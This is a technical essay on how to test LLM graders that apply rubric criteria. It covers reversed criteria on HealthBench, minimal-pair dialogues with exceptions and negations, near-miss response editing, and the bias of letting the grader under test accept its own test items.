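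Independent labels can correct this. In HateCheck, five trained annotators who had not written the texts labelled each one, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. Röttger and colleagues removed the other 22 texts and everything else made from the same templates, 173 texts in total. They also left out categories such as humour, where people don't broadly agree on what is hateful. The remaining labels are hard to dispute, but the suite doesn't test how a model classifies hateful jokes. Similarly, a test of the doctor exception that left out every disputed case would not test how graders handle users who describe their contact with a doctor vaguely.

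Independent labels also can't supply cases that the test writers never thought of. For example, the person who wrote the exception might not think of a user whose doctor assessed a different rash, or assessed the same rash two years ago. A contrast set can therefore prove that a grader misapplies a criterion, but not that it applies the criterion correctly everywhere.

HateCheck addressed this by interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, most of whom had no technical background. Several complained that moderation systems penalise people who quote hateful remarks to condemn them. The researchers added tests for this, and three of the four models classified fewer than a third of the quoted examples correctly. For the doctor exception, interviewees would include clinicians who answer such messages, since they know how patients describe earlier appointments.

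## Reversing criteria on HealthBench to see whether the verdict follows

Writing contrast sets by hand is slow, so Bagaria and colleagues had a language model make larger and cruder changes to HealthBench cases. They changed the response in one experiment and the criterion in another, and concluded that the grader often fails to update its verdict. The first experiment is good evidence of this for their grader, but the second is much weaker because they assumed that reversing a criterion must change every verdict.

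The grader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Mistral-7B wrote the changed responses and criteria. Both are small open models. The paper lists a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, so run-to-run variation probably contributed to the results.

### Changing the response

Bagaria and colleagues drew 500 conversations at random and took one criterion from each. Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs, then had the grader judge each response separately. This produced 493 valid pairs.

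| Verdict on the response meant to satisfy | Verdict on the response meant to violate | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 186 | 37.7% |
| Not met | Met | 88 | 17.8% |
| Met | Met | 107 | 21.7% |
| Not met | Not met | 112 | 22.7% |

Only the first row is correct, and random guessing would put 25% of pairs there. The same counts show that the grader marked 59.4% of the satisfying responses as met, but also 39.6% of the violating ones, so about 60% of its individual verdicts were right. (The paper gives 39.6% as the share of pairs with an unchanged verdict, but its counts for those pairs add up to 44.4%.)

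Some pairs may be faulty, since Mistral-7B won't always have written what the researchers asked for, and they don't report how many pairs they corrected or rejected. But faulty pairs probably explain only part of the result. The small model in *RuACT* satisfied a criterion in its prompt about 91% of the time, whereas Bagaria and colleagues' grader rejected 41% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion.

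Criteria with negative points may explain some of the 88 pairs with both verdicts wrong. A response meets the criterion "recommends leftover antibiotics" by giving bad advice. If either the writer or the grader confused "met" with "good", both verdicts would be reversed.

### Reversing the criterion

For the second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues sampled 1,000 conversations with responses from two more small models, Gemma and LLaMA. Mistral-7B rewrote a criterion to reverse its meaning, and the researchers again checked the rewrites. The grader then judged the same response under both versions of the criterion.

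| Verdicts under the original and reversed criterion | Gemma responses | LLaMA responses |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| Met under both | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| Not met under both | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

The paper counts every unchanged verdict as a failure, which gives failure rates of 83.2% and 67.8%. Whether that is fair depends on the kind of reversal. Two statements are contradictory if exactly one of them must be true. They are contrary if they can't both be true but can both be false. "Advises the user to see a doctor" can be reversed in either way.

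| What the response does | Original: "advises the user to see a doctor" | Contrary: "advises the user against seeing a doctor" | Contradictory: "does not advise the user to see a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Advises against seeing a doctor | Not met | Met | Met |
| Never mentions doctors | Not met | Not met | Met |

The last row could be the response that only explains how to moisturise the eczema user's skin. Its correct verdict stays "not met" under the contrary version, so it is a control case. The same is true of a response that never mentions a drug when the criterion changes from "recommends the drug" to "advises against the drug".

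Criteria with several parts cause the same problem. The strict negation of "names fever and chest pain as warning signs" is "omits fever, chest pain or both". A model asked for the opposite might easily write "names neither fever nor chest pain", which is only a contrary, because a response that names fever alone fails both that version and the original.

The paper doesn't include any of the reversed criteria, so readers can't tell how many were contraries. But 99% of the unchanged Gemma verdicts and 95% of the unchanged LLaMA verdicts were "not met" under both versions, which can be correct for a contrary but never for a strict negation. If some of these responses did fail both versions, their verdicts should not have changed, and excluding them would raise the rate of change among the remaining cases.

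| Responses that correctly fail both versions | Rate of change among the rest, Gemma | Rate of change among the rest, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| 300 | 24.0% | 46.1% |
| 600 | 42.0% | 80.7% |

If there were 800 such responses, the Gemma rate would be 84%. The headline rates could therefore come from either a grader that nearly always ignores reversals or one that usually follows them.

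The changed verdicts aren't necessarily correct either. In the first experiment, 88 of the 274 changes (32%) went in the wrong direction. The second experiment had no correct verdicts to compare with, so the paper counts every change as a success.

The counts also don't suggest that the grader ignored the reversal. If it had, Cohen's kappa between its verdicts under the two versions would be close to 1, apart from run-to-run variation, but kappa is about 0.01 for both sets of responses. About 83% of the Gemma verdicts stayed the same, which is the rate expected by chance given how common "not met" was under both versions. Most responses may have failed both versions, or this grader may answer "not met" to almost anything, and correct verdicts for each item would be needed to tell which. The 39 responses that the grader marked as met under both versions are the only group of near-certain errors,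 because no response can satisfy a criterion and its contrary.

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether a criterion's wording alone, without the response, predicts the verdict. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on 80% of about 43,000 HealthBench criteria and the grader's verdicts on them, then tested it on the rest. They did the same with about 11,000 criteria from HealthBench's harder subset.

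Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" cases, ranged from 80.1% to 88.1% depending on which model had written the responses. Always guessing the more common verdict would score 50%. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. It was 82.6% for the Gemma responses, but always guessing "not met" would probably have scored almost 90%. A classifier trained on research questions rather than medical ones also did better than chance.

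The researchers take this as a warning that the criterion's wording may influence the verdict independently of the response. But a perfect grader's verdicts would also be partly predictable, because some criteria are much easier to satisfy than others. In the invented sample described earlier, about 95% of responses advised seeing a doctor, so anyone who knew that rate could predict a perfect grader's verdict on that criterion about 95% of the time without reading a response.

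Criteria associated with "not met" were longer on average and contained "not" and "fail" more often, which fits this explanation. Longer criteria tend to have more parts to satisfy, and criteria that describe failures often concern mistakes that few responses make. Bagaria and colleagues accept that differences in difficulty could explain the classifier's success, and ran the two experiments partly to rule this out. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would be a more direct check. If it predicted those equally well, the pattern would come from the cases, not the grader.

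The classifier is still useful as a baseline, because a grader can match many labels without reading anything. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) included a baseline that predicted the same ratings for every chatbot reply. It matched human ratings 60.0% of the time, while three current AI graders that read the replies matched them between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time.

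### Newer graders

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the reversal experiment with 2026 graders. On HealthBench with its criteria unchanged, Rao and Callison-Burch found that GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the majority of physicians on 70.4% of verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%. These are their vendors' cheaper models. A grader that is 80% accurate and makes independent errors would get both verdicts right in only 64% of pairs. Even a current grader could therefore score well below 100% on a perfectly constructed reversal test, though deliberately clear pairs should be easier than ordinary cases.

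*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that a current grader's verdicts change when the response changes. GPT-5.6 Terra edited its own answers to 105 HealthBench questions so that they failed every criterion in one rubric, and Gemini 3.8 Flash then graded the edited answers by a second rubric for the same questions. Of the criteria in the second rubric that the original answers had met, between 40% and 70% were no longer met. But the edits were drastic, cutting the answers to about half their length, and the study doesn't report how often the verdict changed on the criteria that the edits targeted.

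*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports the closest result for changes to the criterion. After the switch to a lenient policy, at least 99% of the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, as they should. This figure doesn't measure how many verdicts should have changed but didn't.

### Sensitivity to meaning and invariance to wording

Uyar, in *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, a preprint on the author's website, separates two requirements for a grader. Criterion sensitivity means that the grader responds correctly when the criterion's meaning changes. Criterion invariance means that it stays correct when only the wording changes. Both measures start from the cases that the grader gets right under the base version:

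$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cases right under both the base and the reversed version}}{\text{cases right under the base version}}$$

$$\text{Invariance} = \frac{\text{cases right under the base version and both paraphrases}}{\text{cases right under the base version}}$$

Uyar's harder test has 600 cases, each with two short biographies of the same person. Both biographies are true and differ in one fact. The base criterion gives more weight to the fact in one biography, and the reversed criterion gives more weight to the fact in the other. Exactly one biography should win under each version, so reversing the criterion always changes the correct verdict.

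| Grader | Right under base version | Sensitivity | Invariance | Right under all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 21.7% |

Both graders handled changed wording better than changed meaning. Firmer instructions to follow the criterion didn't reliably help. They raised the last figure to 67.0% for Qwen but lowered it to 13.2% for Llama.

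On an easier test, the criterion was an answer key that named one of two answers, and the reversed key named the other. Qwen, a larger version of Bagaria and colleagues' grader, had a sensitivity of 98.5%, so similar models can follow a reversal when it is simple and unambiguous. But choosing between two answers is a different task from judging one response. Many failures on the biographies came from the order in which the grader saw them, which can't happen when it grades a single response.

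A test needs to measure both invariance and sensitivity. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a grader that never changes its verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that always changes it has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. Averaging the two measures would give both graders the same score. Bagaria and colleagues' reversal test had no equivalent rewrites, so a grader that changed its verdict whenever the text changed would have scored 100%.

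Sensitivity here falls as missed changes increase, and invariance falls as unintended changes increase. However, testing with paraphrases finds only some unintended changes. The doctor exception changes the criterion's meaning but leaves most correct verdicts unchanged, so a grader could handle every paraphrase correctly and still get those control cases wrong.

### Fixing the correct verdict under both versions

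A tester should therefore decide the correct verdict for each item under each version of the criterion before running the grader, because an edit may not change every verdict. Chen and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and edited scientific claims to overstate their evidence. A majority of three human annotators confirmed the intended change for 246 of 288 edits. Edits that turned a single observation into a general property worked in only 26 of 45 cases. Counting the 42 unconfirmed edits as missed changes would have blamed the graders for faulty test items. On the confirmed items, seven graders changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time on average, so the faulty items don't explain the low sensitivity.

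If a tester wants every verdict to change, the reversal must be a strict negation. Skalnes and colleagues used negation for a different purpose, turning penalties into requirements, but their prompt is a good template. It changes "does X" to "does not X" and "fails to X" to "X", keeps every name, number and dose, and forbids broadening or narrowing the criterion. Someone still has to check criteria with several parts, since "does not" can be ambiguous when it applies to a list.

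HealthBench had an apparently mistaken penalty of 8 points for telling a user what to do when emergency services arrive. The physicians working with Hisada and colleagues reversed the points from −8 to +8 without changing the behaviour that the criterion described. This greatly changes the score for such advice but not the correct verdict, because the grader judges only whether the response gave the advice.

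Most real edits are narrower than a reversal and should change verdicts in only one direction. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) includes this requirement in a prompt for a model that will make penalties stricter. Every response that triggered the old penalty should still trigger the new one, and so should some that narrowly avoided the old one.

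The doctor exception has a similar rule. Every response that met the old criterion also meets the new one, so if the grader was right before the edit, any change from "met" to "not met" is an error. A change from "not met" to "met" is correct only if the exception applies.

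## Minimal pairs for exceptions and negations in support dialogues

Bagaria and colleagues tested whether the verdict changed when a criterion's meaning did. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) instead tested whether the verdict stayed the same when they changed only a criterion's sentence structure. They studied conversations between a counsellor and a client in distress, with every criterion in both Korean and English. Two wordings with the same meaning should get the same verdict, so differing verdicts can reveal errors even though nobody labelled the conversations.

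### Four wordings and four client sentences

The study has 12 criteria for the counsellor's behaviour, each written in four ways. The referral criterion is closest to the doctor exception. In the shortened version here, "professional help" means professional counselling or medical care.

| Structure | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor recommends professional help at least once. |
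| Negated | The counsellor does not end the conversation without having recommended professional help. |
| Conditional | If the client has not said that they are already receiving professional help, the counsellor recommends it. |
| Exception | The counsellor recommends professional help. This does not apply if the client has said that they are already receiving it. |

The affirmative version means the same as the negated one, and the conditional version means the same as the exception one. Graders could answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable". "Not applicable" covers conversations where the criterion's own exception holds.

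Han and Kim tested the wordings on 144 short dialogues, 12 per criterion, built as minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two cases that differ in one small respect that changes the correct verdict. Within a criterion, the counsellor's turns stay fixed and one sentence from the client changes. The invented sentences below illustrate the study's four categories, for a counsellor who never recommends professional help.

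| Exception | Client's sentence | Affirmative or negated wording | Conditional or exception wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | "I've been sleeping badly since we broke up." | Violated | Violated |
| Denied | "I'm not seeing a therapist about it." | Violated | Violated |
| Stated outright | "I'm already seeing a therapist about it." | Violated | Not applicable |
| Stated indirectly | "Thursdays with Dr Lee are the only time I talk about it." | Violated | Violated if read literally, not applicable if read as intended |

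The denied case is useful because it has almost the same words as the outright statement. A grader that reacts only to the phrase "seeing a therapist" will wrongly apply the exception, and the absent case can't expose this. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models checking conversations against safety policies often made this kind of error, applying an exception because one phrase resembled its condition and overlooking context that ruled it out.

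The opposite error also occurs. *ContextAdapt* (2026) examined models' own responses instead of their grading, and found that models ignored an exception that applied in 3.5% of responses and used one that didn't apply in 1.3%. A test set therefore needs both cases where the exception is stated and cases where it is denied.

### How often equivalent wordings got different verdicts

The graders were six low-cost models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They judged the 144 constructed dialogues and 60 existing support conversations translated into Korean. The odds that two graders disagreed were 5.6 times as high on the three harder structures as on affirmative criteria. At that ratio, two graders who disagreed on 5% of affirmative criteria, for example, would disagree on about 23% of the harder ones.

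Average kappa between graders from different companies shows the same pattern on the constructed dialogues.

| Structure | Korean criteria | English criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Exception | 0.60 | 0.73 |

All the negated criteria are double negatives ("does not end the conversation without"), so the low Korean figure may not apply to a plain "does not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was a prefix or the word "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

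Larger models also have trouble with exceptions. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on questions that required applying complex rules. Exceptions were the hardest of six types of complication. The models applied 34.6% of them correctly, compared with 42.7% for the easiest type. But the models had to pick the relevant rules from a pool of 200, and a rule they failed to pick counted as an error, so a grader that receives a single criterion should do better.

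Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the difficulty is connecting an exception to the right rule. When GPT-5.5 read whole policies, adding exceptions and conditional rules cut the share of conversations where it found exactly the right violations from 54.0% to 35.3%. When it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, the share was 47.8% without these additions and 51.5% with them. Writing an exception into the criterion it modifies is therefore probably safer than putting it elsewhere in the rubric. An exception's position within a policy can also matter. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, moving it changed 6–9% of verdicts beyond run-to-run variation.

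The criterion already included Han and Kim's exceptions, but verdicts still varied. Across all the Korean conversations, the same grader gave different verdicts for two equivalent wordings in 11.0–14.9% of cases, depending on the pair of structures and the language. Rates for individual graders on the constructed dialogues varied much more. The last column gives Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, over three runs of the same prompt.

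| Grader | Different verdicts, Korean | Different verdicts, English | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 5.6% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% | 7.3% | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.1% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3% | 9.7% | 0.74 |

Some of these differences are run-to-run variation. If chance agreement is about 40%, a kappa of 0.74 means two runs of the same prompt differ on about 16% of verdicts. GPT-5.4 nano's two rates average 17%, so most of its changes could be random. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same calculation gives about 6%, roughly half its average of 13%.

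Han and Kim also ran Claude Opus 5.5 as a reference model, outside the main analysis. On the constructed Korean dialogues with Korean criteria, it changed its verdict between affirmative and negated wordings in 3.5% of cases, and never between conditional and exception wordings. With English criteria, the rates were 0% and 2.2%. Opus is larger than the other graders and also reasoned before answering, so the study can't separate the effects of size and reasoning. Reasoning probably helped, because Zhang and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort improved its results on policies with exceptions but made little difference on policies without them. Opus also returned no verdict in 9.5% of cases, mostly because it reached the output limit. If those were the harder cases, the reported rates understate how often the wording changes its verdict.

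### A correct rationale with an inverted verdict

One criterion requires the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn. The negated version is that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. In one dialogue the counsellor did summarise, and Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "met" for both English wordings and for the affirmative Korean one. For the negated Korean wording it answered "violated", giving the reason that the counsellor had summarised. Haiku correctly identified the summary but applied the criterion as if it prohibited one.

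The error was common on this criterion. In 25 combinations of grader and dialogue, the verdict changed between the affirmative and negated wordings in Korean but not in English. In 23 of those, the negated Korean verdict was the opposite of the other three. Kappa between graders from different companies was −0.05 on the negated Korean version and 0.58 on the English one. These two figures are unreliable because each rests on 12 dialogues with the same counsellor's turns. Han and Kim hadn't planned to analyse individual criteria, and they present these results as exploratory.

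Haiku made this error even though it wrote its rationale before its verdict and got the facts right. On average, asking for a rationale first improved agreement between graders, from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean criteria and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones. Adding an example of a response that satisfies the criterion and one that violates it raised agreement on negated criteria by a similar amount or less.

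Someone who read only the rationales would correctly conclude that Haiku had understood the dialogue, and might never notice the wrong verdict. Automated scoring can also miss the contradiction. The software in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI graders, doesn't infer verdicts from free text, so a wrong verdict still counts as wrong when the explanation is correct. A separate check can look for contradictions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) used GPT-4o to label each rationale as consistent with its verdict, contradictory or unclear, without judging the code under review. The checking model might also invert a double negative, so a tester should give it the affirmative wording.

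Han and Kim advise writing requirements affirmatively where possible. That is easy for the closing summary, but anyone adding an exception still has to state when the requirement doesn't apply.

### What a changed verdict proves without human labels

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) showed that contradictory answers can reveal errors even when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, rotating a chessboard without pawns can't affect who is winning. A superhuman chess engine sometimes changed its evaluation considerably after a rotation, so at least one of the two evaluations had to be wrong.

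Equivalent criteria work in the same way. Suppose a grader judges $N$ pairs and gives different verdicts on a share $f$ of them. At least one verdict is wrong in each of those $fN$ pairs, and there are $2N$ verdicts in total, so the grader's error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \ge \frac{fN}{2N} = \frac{f}{2}$$

GPT-5.4 nano's 24.3% therefore means that at least 12% of its verdicts on those pairs were wrong, even if the changes were random. The figure doesn't identify which ones.

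The true error rate can be much higher. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes that two experts who disagree can't both be right, but full agreement is consistent with any number of errors. For example, a grader that ignores the exception in both wordings would pass. Using several graders doesn't solve this, because they can agree with each other without agreeing with humans (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026).

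The bound also depends on the two wordings being equivalent. Claude drafted all the criteria, instructions and dialogues, and no human reviewed them before the graders ran. Han and Kim checked the Korean criteria against the English ones by translating them back, but they report no separate check that the affirmative and negated versions match. Some pairs are doubtful. For example, one criterion requires the counsellor to ask about the client's situation before giving the first advice. A counsellor who never asks and never advises hasn't broken the negated version, but has arguably broken the affirmative one.

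Some changes in verdict may also be harmless. If a grader answers "met" for the conditional wording and "not applicable" for the exception wording, its verdicts are inconsistent, but the score is the same if the rubric counts an exception as met. Han and Kim merged these two verdicts when comparing languages and got nearly the same result. They don't report how often verdicts changed with the two merged.

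The study can't show whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest Korean rate because it is a better grader or because a related model wrote the materials. Leaving out both Claude graders widened the gap in kappa between Korean and English criteria from 0.058 to 0.085, so they didn't cause that gap. But the other four graders still read Claude's wordings, and any flaw in those would have affected them too.

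### Literal and intended readings of an indirect statement

In 36 of the constructed dialogues, the client stated the exception only indirectly, so the literal reading of the criterion and the reading its writer intended give different verdicts. Between 43% and 92% of verdicts matched the literal reading, depending on the grader and the language of the criterion. GPT-5.4 nano gave the literal verdict about 90% of the time in both languages, and the two Gemini models about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave it 78% of the time with Korean criteria and 65% with English ones, so translating a rubric can change the verdicts on boundary cases.

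A high share isn't necessarily better or worse. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments showing that people consider both a rule's text and its purpose when deciding whether someone has broken it. Claude also wrote the "intended" verdicts, so they aren't evidence of what counsellors would want. The results show that replacing one grader with another can change how a rubric treats indirect statements, even if its wording stays the same.

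### Four sentences for the doctor exception

The same design works for the user with the itchy patch. The response doesn't advise seeing a doctor, and only the user's last sentence changes.

| Doctor's assessment | User's last sentence | Old criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | "It gets worse after I shower." | Not met | Not met |
| Denied | "No doctor has looked at it." | Not met | Not met |
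| Stated outright | "A doctor looked at it on Monday and said it's eczema." | Not met | Met |
| Stated indirectly | "The cream I was prescribed on Monday hasn't helped yet." | Not met | Clinicians must decide |

A tester can also check whether the grader treats equivalent wordings alike by rewriting the new criterion as a conditional: "If the user has not said that a doctor has already assessed the problem, the response advises the user to see a doctor." Both wordings should state that the criterion counts as met when a doctor has assessed the problem, since otherwise they may not be equivalent. If the grader was right under the old criterion, and its verdicts differ between the two wordings when the user says outright that a doctor has assessed the problem, it missed the change under one wording. If they differ when the user denies this, the grader changed a verdict that should have stayed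 the same.

Han and Kim's data could also provide a direct measure of missed changes. They changed affirmative wording to exception wording for all 12 criteria, which is the same kind of edit as adding the doctor exception. They report only comparisons between equivalent wordings, but they released every verdict, so anyone could count how often a grader failed to switch to "not applicable" when the client explicitly stated the exception.

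Four sentences can expose an error, but they are too few to show how common it is. Han and Kim's 12 dialogues per criterion came from shared templates, so an oddity in one template could affect several results. For the doctor exception, a tester should vary the complaint as well as the wording, for example by adding cases about a cough or a sore knee.

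## Writing near-miss responses by the smallest edit

Han and Kim kept the counsellor's turns fixed and changed one sentence from the client. A tester can also edit the response to produce a near miss, which seems to meet the criterion but narrowly fails it, or seems to fail but narrowly meets it. "A doctor would probably call this eczema" is a near miss for the referral criterion because it mentions a doctor without advising the user to see one.

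In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether adding a criterion would improve a rubric. They had a language model write pairs of responses, one that met the criterion and one that didn't, then asked a model which response was better. Much of their procedure can also be used to test graders, though that wasn't their purpose.

### Editing from both sides

The model first writes the best response it can that meets the proposed criterion (the target) and every criterion already in the rubric. It then makes the smallest edit that causes the response to fail the target. The editing prompt requires the model to change only what the failure requires, preserve the remaining content, grammar and organisation, and stop as soon as the response fails the target. The model must also check that the edit violates the target and doesn't just reword the response. If an attempt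 is unsuccessful, the model receives feedback and edits the original response again.

Let $x$ be the user's query, $c$ the target, $c_k$ any other criterion in the rubric, $a^+$ the source response and $a^-$ the edited one. The verdict $v$ is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". Yang and colleagues keep a pair only if

$$v(x,a^+,c)=1, \qquad v(x,a^-,c)=0, \qquad v(x,a^+,c_k)=v(x,a^-,c_k)=1 \ \text{ for every } c_k$$

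This method's weakness is that the smallest edit is often a deletion, which can make the response worse in other ways. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question that asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. The rubric requires the answer 29, and the target requires checking the options in at least two separate reasoning steps. The source response factorises the three composite numbers and then explains why 29 is prime. Editing it to fail the target leaves only "Answer: (C)." The comparing model picks the source response because it justifies the answer, but a good justification doesn't need two separate steps.

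The second direction avoids this by starting from a strong response that fails the target. The model writes the best response it can, $b^-$, that violates the target and meets every other criterion. The prompt tells it to look for a valid answer first, and to introduce an error only if no correct answer can violate the target. The model then makes the smallest edit that meets the target, which gives $b^+$. The acceptance checks are the same:

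$$v(x,b^+,c)=1, \qquad v(x,b^-,c)=0, \qquad v(x,b^+,c_k)=v(x,b^-,c_k)=1 \ \text{ for every } c_k$$

In the example, $b^-$ explains in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The edit splits this explanation into two steps, and the comparing model rates the two responses as equally good. A criterion enters the rubric only if it improves the response in both directions, so this one is rejected.

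The two directions also catch different errors in a grader. A grader that fails any poor response would correctly mark "Answer: (C)." as not met, but only because the response is poor. The same grader would probably pass the one-step explanation, which is good but still fails the target.

Yang and colleagues tested whether seeing responses helps a model choose between rubrics. They took 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks and had Gemini 3.1 Pro add one plausible but harmful criterion to each rubric. Two other models then tried to identify the better rubric, either from the text of both rubrics or from responses written to fit them. A tie earned half credit.

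| Comparing model | Benchmark | Accuracy from rubric texts | Accuracy from responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RubricBench | 72% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | HealthBench | 40% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ResearchQA | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | RubricBench | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | HealthBench | 15% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | ResearchQA | 34% | 65% |

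Calling every comparison a tie would score 50%, and reading the rubrics scored lower than that in five of the six rows. The scores were low partly because Gemini had chosen the criteria to look plausible on paper. But someone who reviews only the text of an edit could make the same mistake, and responses on both sides of the edit would make its effect easier to see.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues used the finished rubrics to pick the better of two responses. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 76.1% for rubrics developed with only the first kind of pair, 77.3% with only the second, and 79.2% with both. The differences are modest, but they suggest that each kind of pair improves the rubrics.

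### Adapting the pairs to test a grader

*Rubrics on Trial* uses verdicts to filter pairs of responses and measures which response a model prefers. A grader test measures the verdicts themselves, so it doesn't need the preference. The grader should see each response separately, as it would in use, and each response needs a correct verdict under both versions of the criterion.

Requiring all other criteria to stay met works only for rubrics without penalties. The invented rubric for the rash deducts 5 points for recommending leftover antibiotics, and a good response should not meet that criterion. Instead, the edit should leave the verdict on every other criterion unchanged, so that any change in the correct score comes from the target criterion.

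Where possible, the tester should replace words instead of deleting them. Removing "See a doctor to check whether this is eczema" creates an obvious failure. Changing it to "A doctor would probably call this eczema" keeps the response about the same length and still mentions a doctor and eczema, so the grader has to work out whether the sentence gives advice.

### When the grader accepts its own test items

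In *Rubrics on Trial*, the model that writes the responses also checks them. The most important change is to avoid using the grader under test for this check, because it would discard the pairs it misreads.

In Bagaria and colleagues' experiment, the grader gave both expected verdicts on only 37.7% of pairs. Using that grader to decide which pairs to keep would have removed the rest and raised its score to 100%.

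Circular acceptance can make a perfect grader look worse than a poor one. Suppose a model writes 100 pairs. The edit works in 90 of them, but in the other 10 the edited response still meets the criterion. The grader under test judges all the source responses correctly but gives the wrong verdict on 30% of the edited ones. It accepts 63 of the 90 valid pairs, along with three faulty pairs where it wrongly judges that the edit worked.

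| Who accepts the pairs | Valid pairs kept | Faulty pairs kept | Score of the grader under test | Score of a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader under test | 63 | 3 | 100% | 95% |
| An unrelated model that misreads 10% of edited responses | 81 | 1 | 70% | 99% |
| People who make no mistakes | 90 | 0 | 70% | 100% |

In practice the first score would be below 100%, because the grader's verdicts vary between runs. If each verdict has a 7.3% chance of changing, as in the Japanese study, the grader would get both verdicts right in about 86% of the accepted pairs on a second run. That figure would measure only run-to-run variation, even though it looks like a believable accuracy.

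The remedy is to have people or an unrelated model decide which pairs to accept. People are the safer choice for a small test set. The second row of the table assumes that the unrelated model's errors are independent of the grader's, but both models can find the same sentence confusing, and the pairs that matter most will then still be rejected. If a model decides, someone should at least read the pairs it rejects. Chen and colleagues found that faulty edits are common enough to need checking.

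*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for responses that meet every criterion in a rubric but are still bad. One agent writes the response and names its defect, and an "independent" judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. The two agents have separate prompts, but the judge isn't truly independent because both run on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If the model gets a fact wrong, the judge may confirm a defect that doesn't exist.

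### Sources of hard cases

*Rubric Armor* is still useful for ideas, such as a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the criterion asks only for the capital, the correct verdict is "met", and a grader that answers "not met" is judging the whole response instead of the criterion. *Rubricon* (2026) includes a prompt for writing such cases, which asks for the weakest plausible response that satisfies every criterion, doing only as much as each one needs. These responses complement good responses that narrowly fail.

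Rao and Callison-Burch provide a list of borderline cases in CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations that accompanies Autorubric. About 20 of its conversations are deliberately ambiguous or difficult, and they fall into eight categories:

- a response that does well on one criterion and badly on another, such as a well-written falsehood
- a mostly correct response with one subtle or outdated error
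- a length that suits a simple question but not a complex one
- a question where a criterion may not apply
- correct advice for the wrong country, climate or culture
- a polite refusal that is appropriate but doesn't answer the question
- a correct but unsatisfying response, or an entertaining but unhelpful one
- a simplification that may be misleading

Several of these suggest cases for the doctor exception. For example, "I can't assess skin problems" sounds cautious, like a referral, but doesn't tell the user to see anyone.

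Gemini 3 Flash, the main grader in the study, was too lenient with factual errors. It passed 11 of the 28 inaccurate responses and failed only two of the 72 accurate ones. It also had trouble deciding when a criterion didn't apply. Only one criterion had a "not applicable" option, and the reference labels for it included nine such cases. The grader chose the option 16 times and was right in six. This matters for exceptions, where the grader has to recognise when a requirement no longer holds. However, a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, and a second round of annotation on 50 of the conversations agreed only moderately on factual accuracy (a kappa of 0.62). Some of the grader's apparent errors may therefore be due to faulty labels.

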